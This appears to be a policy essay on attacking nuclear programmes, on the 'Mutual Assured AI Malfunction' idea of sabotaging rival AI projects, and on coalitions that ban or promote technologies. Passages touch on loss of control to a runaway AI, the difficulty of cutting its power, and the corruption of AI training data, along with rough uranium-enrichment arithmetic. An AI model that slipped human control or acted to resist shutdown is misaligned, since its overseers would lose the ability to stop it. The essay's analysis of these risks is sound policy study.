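Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War. They found that several had delayed the target's programme, though often only modestly. Some attacks destroyed a plant essential to the programme, and others worked indirectly, for instance by making foreign suppliers more cautious. Kreps and Fuhrmann doubted that the conditions behind past successes would hold for Iran.

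Whether force can stop a programme depends heavily on the type of plant. A reactor is large and takes years to build, and neither Iraq nor Syria could easily replace one without foreign help. Syria never rebuilt al-Kibar. Centrifuges are small enough to hide in tunnels or ordinary buildings, and Iran makes its own.

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Trump called the destruction total, the Pentagon said the programme had been delayed by up to two years, and a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at only a few months.

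Much depends on enriched uranium that may have survived the June attack. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when the centrifuges remove most of the unwanted uranium. By the standard measure, material at 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is 90%.

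Iran would need only a small plant to enrich this stock to weapons grade. By a rough calculation, making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, about enough for one bomb, would take some 56 units of enrichment work. One of Iran's better centrifuges does about 5 units a year, so a single group of 174 could finish in under a month. Iran would still have to turn the material into a working weapon, and Israel has killed some of the scientists who might have done that. But destroying thousands of centrifuges delays a bomb much less if the stock and a few hundred machines survive.

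### What inspectors can no longer see

An attack can also leave outsiders knowing less about the programme, because inspectors lose access and the target state moves what is left. Attackers often know less than they think even before they strike. When the 1991 Gulf War began, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, and they added six more during the war. A study commissioned by the US Air Force reported that inspectors later found more than 20. Inspectors backed by the Council's authority discovered and dismantled more of the programme than the bombers had.

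Inspectors had been visiting Iran's main enrichment plants until the bombing began. IAEA guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had not verified Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% for 17 months, and that Iran still refused access to the bombed sites. Since the bombing, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

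Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency told its members in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it thinks Iran keeps enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency fears Iran could be moving some of this uranium to the area of the plant.

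Iran says that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Iran is probably breaking its inspection agreement, but its fear has some basis, since an attacker could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose targets. The attackers now have less information than they had in June 2025 for deciding whether to strike again, and they may assume the worst.

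### What the target wants afterwards

Bombing a nuclear programme may convince a government that the weapon is too dangerous to pursue, or that only the weapon can protect it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to study how Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision or a well-organised programme, and Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret programme to enrich uranium. This route was slower and harder, and the Iraqis managed it badly, but ten years later they were close to being able to build a bomb.

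Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam would probably have sought a bomb eventually, and that Iraq still had none when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Syria supports their case better, because it fell into civil war in 2011 and the jihadist group Islamic State later held the region where the reactor had stood. In both countries the delay lasted until an unrelated crisis that no attacker could have planned.

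An attack can delay a programme but make the government more determined to complete it. Suppose a government needs two years to build a bomb and there is a 30% chance that it will decide to do so. An attack lengthens the work to five years but raises the chance to 60%. Between the second year and the fifth, the attack reduces the chance of a bomb from 30% to zero. After that, it doubles the chance, unless the attacker strikes again or uses the delay to reach an agreement.

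Trump tried to use the second campaign to secure an agreement. On 17 June 2026 he and Iran's president signed a memorandum that declared the war over. Under its main terms, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the United States would lift its blockade and let Iran sell oil, and the two would negotiate over the nuclear programme for 60 days (Axios, *READ*, 2026). Iran affirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but until a final deal it only had to keep its programme as it was (Fortune, 2026). The two governments agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched stock under IAEA supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. They left the question of enrichment itself to the final deal.

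The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need one, and in early December Iran's foreign minister said that his country was ready for either talks or war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). So far, two bombing campaigns have obtained less from Iran than the 2015 agreement, under which Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and let inspectors check that it had done so.

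Nobody outside Iran's leadership knows whether it now wants a bomb more than before. Iran still says it will return to full inspections when conditions allow. But the 2026 attack killed Khamenei, whose religious ruling against nuclear weapons Iranian officials had often cited, and his successors can see that nobody has bombed North Korea since it acquired nuclear weapons.

Another campaign would also hurt the United States. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war, and its effect on prices, for the Republican losses in the November midterm elections. The Arms Control Association thinks this makes Trump unlikely to escalate, but he has called bombing Iran "the only answer" in the long term and said he would do it again.

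## Threatening to sabotage another state's AI project

If the United States and China came to fear each other's AI projects as Israel feared Iran's nuclear programme, each could damage the other's projects, and either could start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this mutual vulnerability could keep the peace. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state refrains from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

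### How the threat is supposed to work

A state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop new weapons faster than anyone else could, perhaps including some that neutralised its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger everybody, including its allies. Its rivals have reason to fear both outcomes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think either outcome would most likely come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months might then become too large for anyone to close.

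Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. They could go on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder measures gives the other state a chance to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose ways to make the arrangement less dangerous. States would discuss in advance which projects alarm them and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a race, and let other states check where their chips are and how they are used. If nobody takes these steps, Hendrycks and Khoja expect frightened governments to attack AI projects anyway, but with worse information. They hope MAIM will hold for some years and then develop into agreements that each side can verify.

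The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

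### The chance of being stopped

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. Most concern whether rivals can see the project, tell when it crosses a threshold and halt it. The threatened state must also believe that its rivals would dare to act and that it will be better off if it holds back.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, being stopped would cost it 50, and holding back is worth 0. If q is the chance that rivals stop the project, going ahead is worth on average

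100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q

This is negative only if q is more than two-thirds, so a smaller chance of being stopped does not deter the state. The threshold depends on what the state expects to win and lose.

| | Value of success | Cost of being stopped | Value of holding back | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 100 | 50 | 0 | 67% |
| **Larger prize** | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
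| **State can soon resume** | 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| **Rival may win if it holds back** | 100 | 50 | −40 | 93% |

To stop a project, rivals must detect it, recognise the danger in time, decide to attack, and succeed. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The rivals then have about a 66% chance of stopping the project, which is slightly too low to deter the state even in the starting case.

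Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, object that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme rivals destroy. If that were exactly true, holding back would be worth −50 in the example, and a state would be deterred only if it were certain to be stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because they want states to give up the most dangerous methods rather than all AI development. A state that could keep its profitable AI services would have more to gain from restraint.

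Leaders may also dislike risk and hold back at lower odds than those in the table. But MIRI points out that fear of a rival's success could make them accept risks they would normally refuse.

### What rivals can see

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects for threats of sabotage to work. Governments can detect incoming missiles, but a rival might hide a data centre or spread a training run across many sites. Even an open project reveals little about what its AI can do. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much, which he says is why DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service,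 the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new design that was dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have such lax security that a capable intelligence agency could learn what it needed.

More recent evidence makes the size of a project a less reliable signal. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Outsiders have usually overestimated the number of operations. A rival that set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of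 these models.

Spies might do better than satellites, but even people inside a laboratory can find its progress hard to judge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative to avoid helping other developers.

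Computing power still matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, because the company also had good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling both research labour and research computing doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. Rivals would therefore want to know how much computing power goes to experiments rather than to serving customers, but the two uses are hard for outsiders to distinguish.

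Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish that split, along with the share of research that AI performs and how well people oversee it. The company also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations. These evaluators would help a rival government more than better satellites would if it trusted them, but it would have to agree to the choice of evaluators.

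### A line that developers cross gradually

Automating research can take years, unlike launching a missile, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could advance in steps too small to justify a war. Banning only the dangerous ability is also hard. MIRI notes that a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers can improve a model after training in ways they did not foresee.

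Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors with no human involved. They say the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

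The comparison with attacking a power grid is weaker than it looks, because a government knows when it is attacking a grid. A developer whose AI does 60% of the research in spring and 80% by autumn may never make a decision that anyone could identify as crossing the line.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", roughly twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In its IPO filing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. If well-informed people can disagree about whether a company has met its own threshold, two hostile governments are unlikely to agree about each other's companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are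 improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The speed of a recursion makes this problem worse. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which is closer to their range than to Abecassis's. But a year is little time for rival governments to agree on what to forbid, and the last and fastest stage would take only part of that year.

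### Delaying a project or ending it

Developers watch a training run closely, so they may notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Attacks on hardware have limits too. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

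Cutting off an AI project's electricity is harder than it sounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that even the American government could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system in its own country. In two recent incidents, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. A foreign attacker could ignore the legal limits, but it would still have to deal with the backup generators.

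In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out a larger attack, on hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without ending a project. The threat forces a determined state to spend money on protection and may push it towards less alarming methods. If the state fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for slowing a project down, but it leaves a much weaker case for deterrence, because a state that expects only a delay has less to fear. Fortification is also ambiguous evidence of a state's intentions, since any developer has reason to protect valuable software from thieves.

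Better security around AI projects could make deterrence by sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to a race, but warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible as security improves. States would then be able to threaten one another only with missiles.

### Who counts as the aggressor

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They also predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what Mazarr quotes as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Another invented calculation shows why. Suppose a state expects to lose 100 if a rival becomes dominant and 30 if it attacks successfully, including losses from retaliation. It does better to attack once it thinks the chance of dominance is above 30%, even if the project will probably not bring dominance. If the loss from dominance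 would be 300, the threshold falls to 10%. Higher stakes therefore reduce the evidence an attacker needs and also make the developer harder to deter.

A state that sabotages another's AI project also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so the United States might not believe their threats of sabotage.

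During the Cold War, fear of retaliation discouraged both sides from striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this as a formula for how large the gain from a nuclear first strike must be to justify it:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If I is 0 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if success would bring a gain of more than 1,000. With a 10% chance, the gain must exceed 9,000. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. Mazarr raises a related objection, that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither being able to disarm the other.

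Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They argue that the pursuit of total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that a state threatening to sabotage the project is trying to preserve a balance of power. They add that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

The argument for MAIM is strong against a government that openly seeks permanent military supremacy, but much weaker against one whose companies are building products that might also give it supremacy, which is closer to the present situation. The argument also assumes that states would attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Mazarr sees little sign of this so far. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which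 putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a state would gain less from winning the race and would be easier to deter, but its rivals would also have less reason to risk a war to stop it. If Hendrycks is right, they would have every reason to act, but the developer might accept almost any risk. Leaders will act on what they believe, as Mueller stresses in the same collection, and a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war.

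Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI industries, while improving their intelligence gathering and making those industries harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want an AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to keep projects vulnerable. The situation would probably be calmer once both sides had resilient industries. Until then, a government that saw its rival strengthening the defences around its data centres might think it was losing its last chance to act.

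### The law of covert sabotage

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI by corrupting its training data. Many governments judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack, so an operation that set fire to a data centre would probably count. Corn and Jensen think corrupting data is unlikely to be a use of force, because it would waste money and time but break nothing. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment, though according to Corn and Jensen no state has officially said so.

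Sabotage that falls short of force may still be unlawful intervention, which requires coercion over a matter that each state may decide for itself, such as economic policy. Corn and Jensen think much depends on the intended result. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's choices, this might be coercion, but a narrower operation might not be. They conclude that carefully limited sabotage might break no rule, much as no general rule forbids espionage.

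Some governments read the law more strictly. France said in 2019 that a state which hacks French systems violates French sovereignty, even without force or coercion. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no such separate rule.

Even the permissive view justifies secret sabotage more easily than it justifies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on deterrence. A threat deters only if the other state knows about it, and a government that says "stop this project or we will wreck it" has announced that it intends to coerce. If it threatens a missile strike, the announcement may itself be an illegal threat of force.

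A state that sabotaged another's AI project is unlikely to be able to justify it as self-defence. Corn and Jensen find it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an armed attack or an imminent one. They also think that in most cases it would not be an unlawful intervention, and so would not justify countermeasures. The law does not yet treat a bid for dominance as an armed attack, though Hendrycks and Khoja may persuade governments that it is aggression.

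A state that feared a loss of control over AI might instead plead necessity. Necessity excuses a breach of international law that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, but it cannot excuse the use of force. At most, it could excuse less severe measures, and the state would have to show that nothing milder would have worked.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

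On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three commercial data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The attack shut down two of the three zones that make up Amazon's Emirati operations. It also disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026).

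Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations.

The strikes show that a state may treat a privately owned data centre as a target and that drones can disable one, but they are poor evidence that MAIM would work. Nobody has shown that the buildings housed a project to build superintelligence, and Iran was not trying to deter one. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* places the attack within Iran's wider retaliation against the Gulf states. The strikes also did not test whether an attacker could stop a large AI project whose developer had spare data centres elsewhere.

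Iran was already at war when it hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas China would have to decide whether to start a war with a nuclear-armed state by attacking a data centre in the United States.

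## How coalitions promote or forbid a technology

A government that cannot go ahead with a technology alone, or stop a rival alone, may do better with partners. Several states might cool the planet together over everyone else's objections, or ban a kind of AI and try to hold outsiders to the ban.

### Just enough members to act

In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) assume that harmed powers would stop any small actor whose cooling hurt much of the world, but that a strong enough coalition could go ahead. In their model, each region has a preferred amount of cooling, based on what climate models project for it. A coalition can act if it holds more than half of the world's power, measured, for example, by economic output or population. It then picks the level of cooling best for its members as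 a group, and outsiders must accept it.

An agreement to cut emissions needs as many members as possible, but countries would rather stay out. By contrast, outsiders want to join a cooling coalition so that they can influence the temperature, and members want to keep them out for the same reason.

Suppose there are five equally powerful states. Three want 0.5 degrees of cooling and two want 1.5, and each state's loss is the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets. The three can act without the others, in which case they choose 0.5 degrees and lose nothing, while each outsider loses 1. If they admit one outsider, the best level for the four is 0.75 degrees. With all five it is 0.9, so the original three lose 0.16 each and the other two lose 0.36 each. Admitting both outsiders therefore reduces the total loss from 2 to 1.2, but leaves the three states that control admission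 worse off.

Kate Ricke told an online geoengineering group that members of the winning coalition in the simulations always did better than they would have in a coalition open to everyone, and that excluded regions generally did worse. South Asia's result depended on how power was measured. It was in the coalition when the measure was population, and avoided an extra 3% of the damage that climate change would otherwise have done to it, but it was left out and lost 6% when the measure was economic output.

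Such small gains might not be worth a quarrel with trading partners. Ricke listed good foreign relations, the direct costs and the "fickle outcomes" of the game among the reasons to prefer a global coalition. The model did not include the cost of spraying, and Ricke warned against treating its regional results as forecasts.

Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, object that the model assumes outsiders do not spray. This removes Weitzman's free driver from the problem. In the example, the two excluded states want 1.5 degrees of cooling and could add the missing degree themselves. The coalition can ignore outsiders who want less cooling than it does, but these two want more, so it could keep the level at 0.5 only by deterring them.

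### Which coalitions would hold together

*SRM on the table* (Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2023) models coalitions that choose both emission cuts and solar geoengineering. It divides the world into 17 regions and finds 1,853 coalitions that hold at least half of world output but would fall below half if any member left. Without solar geoengineering, only one of these is stable, meaning that no member would rather see it break up. With solar geoengineering, between 493 and 666 are stable, depending on how harmful the side effects are. On a stricter test, in which the other members keep cooperating after one leaves, the number falls to between 91 and 229.

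Under one set of assumptions, Pezzoli and colleagues also tried adding outsiders to these coalitions one at a time, and found that none of the coalitions had an incentive to grow. Canada usually refused to join hot countries that wanted a lot of cooling, and China refused to join coalitions that demanded deep emission cuts. Most of the fall in temperature came from particles rather than lower emissions.

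Other models predict a global coalition. *Turning the Global Thermostat* (Rickels, Quaas and colleagues, 2018) found that some countries would gain significantly from getting their preferred level. But in later work by Rickels, summarised by Pezzoli and colleagues, any country may join the coalition, and nearly all have a strong incentive to do so because members decide the level. The two kinds of model differ mainly in who controls admission, and neither shows how a real coalition would settle this.

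### What happened when people negotiated

These models assume that governments choose partners according to the climate they want. Researchers led by the Centre for Future Generations have tested how people bargain when they have other concerns too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the work and summarises it in *Who decides?* (2026).

Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led three two-day crisis simulations. The 35 participants were academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners from several countries. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, in a world with today's rivalries. None of the simulations produced an agreed framework for governing particles in the stratosphere. Sovereignty and strategic competition drove the talks more than the climate did. Some players used the unclear line between research and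 deployment to protect their own countries' experiments. Players often overlooked the scientific representatives, especially early on. Countries that could not check the evidence for themselves bargained from a weaker position.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) reaches a similar view by another method. Its four scenarios for 2036 draw on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with another 130 people, and 22 experts made a separate assessment. In one scenario, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can establish whether the accusation is true. The study concludes that shared values, rivalry or the cost of living may shape decisions more than climate science does.

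Three simulations with 35 people are weak evidence of what governments would do, particularly since the organisers deliberately chose difficult conditions. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that states would choose partners by preferred temperature. If governments turn to their allies instead, the members of a cooling coalition may want quite different amounts of cooling, and they will find it harder to agree on a level than the models suggest.

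The participants also wanted a broad framework, and a smaller group might have succeeded. *On the Design of an International Governance Framework for Geoengineering* (2014) recommends restricted membership even for a temporary moratorium on deployment, because members of a small group may differ less in what they want.

### A ban led by two countries

The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also start with a small coalition, led by the United States and China, that tried to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The coalition would seek every country because they estimate that a narrower pause would let other developers catch up. If the United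 States paused alone, a Chinese company would do so in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another developer would do so in perhaps two years.

The agreement limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations used in training | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance, and it may use only listed methods |
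| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical systems |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit. Members could keep using them but could not train them much further.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and, at their fastest realistic setting, two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what members did with the chips, and would track new chips from the factory onwards.

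These limits would soon fail if research continued freely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so inspectors could interview many of them. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

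An executive council would run the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. Either could veto the decisions of the technical body that carries out the agreement. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of both, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services to catch each other cheating, as they would without an agreement. With the agreement, they could compare what they found with a declared list of sites and chips.

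### When a state refuses to join

Suppose a rich country refuses to sign the draft agreement and owns 20,000 H100 chips when the agreement takes effect. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, but neither the limits nor that presumption binds a country that never accepted them.

The coalition would first refuse to sell the country chips or the machines to make them. It could also stop the country from renting chips abroad or using members' AI models over the internet. Members could keep using chips under supervision, which would give the country a reason to join. Most of this would be lawful, subject to any trade promises members had made. But the country would still have the chips it already owned. A training run on 20,000 H100s at their usual speed could pass the upper limit in a day and a half.

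The coalition would then want to know what the country was doing with its chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. Even at a known site, inspectors could not check the chips without the country's consent.

Members would next apply diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft has much less legal support for this step. It obliges members to assist "reasonable measures" against outsiders' projects, or at least not to impede them. A member that signs gives up its own right to object, but it cannot waive the rights of a country that refused to sign. Sabotage or bombing would need a separate justification, such as self-defence, but that requires an armed attack, and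 training an AI system is not one.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, is more explicit about force. It argues that any government that understood the danger would want to join a ban, because superintelligence would kill its own people too. If a leader disagreed, the page says, the major powers should make clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and should use force as a last resort. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The legal case for that strike was weak even though the IAEA had just found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and the country in this example has no such duties.

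The page acknowledges that a government might be reckless enough to go ahead if it thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The coalition would probably face a government like this, one that had seen the same evidence and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse suggests that such a government should doubt its own judgement, but no rule obliges it to.

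The coalition's best legal option would be the UN Security Council. The United States and China could propose a resolution that required every country to observe the limits and, if necessary, authorised force. If it passed, it would bind even the country that refused to sign. If that country was Russia, it could veto the resolution.

A coalition can also try to remove an outsider's reason for going ahead. In Finus and Furini's model of a climate agreement, geoengineering becomes less worthwhile as countries cut emissions, and beyond a certain total no country wants it. If that total is 100 and outsiders cut 20, members can prevent geoengineering by cutting 80. Such an agreement can be stable because, if a member leaves, the cuts may collapse and some country may start spraying. The harm from spraying must be large enough to keep members in, but small enough that they believe the others would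 let it happen. The model treats all countries as identical, though much of the real dispute comes from their differences.

### What more members add

New members bring a coalition skills, money, runways and markets, but how much they help it stop an outsider depends on what they supply. If any of four countries could sell the outsider an engine, all four have to refuse to block the sale. If each has an 80% chance of refusing and they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only 41%. If the four countries instead each control a different step in making a chip, and nobody else can perform any of those steps, one refusal is enough, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%. Real governments do not decide independently, since a powerful customer would put pressure on all four at once.

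Wide membership also gives a coalition political legitimacy, and it may help turn a limit into customary law that binds most outsiders. But a coalition does not gain authority over outsiders by reaching a particular size, and a hundred states acting together owe outsiders the same duty to prevent harm as one state does.

The rules on force are stricter still. Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. NATO lacked that authorisation when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and having 19 members did not make up for it. States can give an organisation powers over themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets it intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Those powers rest on the members' consent and do not extend to countries outside the union.

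### Whether middle powers could hold back a leader

Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Britain and South Korea, which have large economies but much less power than the United States or China. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that none can match either country in AI, but that together they can keep some choice over the technology they use. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain should help organise them. Canada has chosen to build its own AI capacity and form coalitions on particular issues, according to *Canada's AI Playbook* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

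So far these coalitions have produced more statements than constraints. In November 2026, Canada and other governments joined the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which describes building safe AI as a "common responsibility". Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also joined. Since these developers were willing to sign the declaration, signing it probably does not commit them to stopping anything they planned to do.

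Some middle powers may prefer to join a leading state rather than restrain it. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a G7 lunch in June, the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the proposal, but the meeting produced nothing binding.

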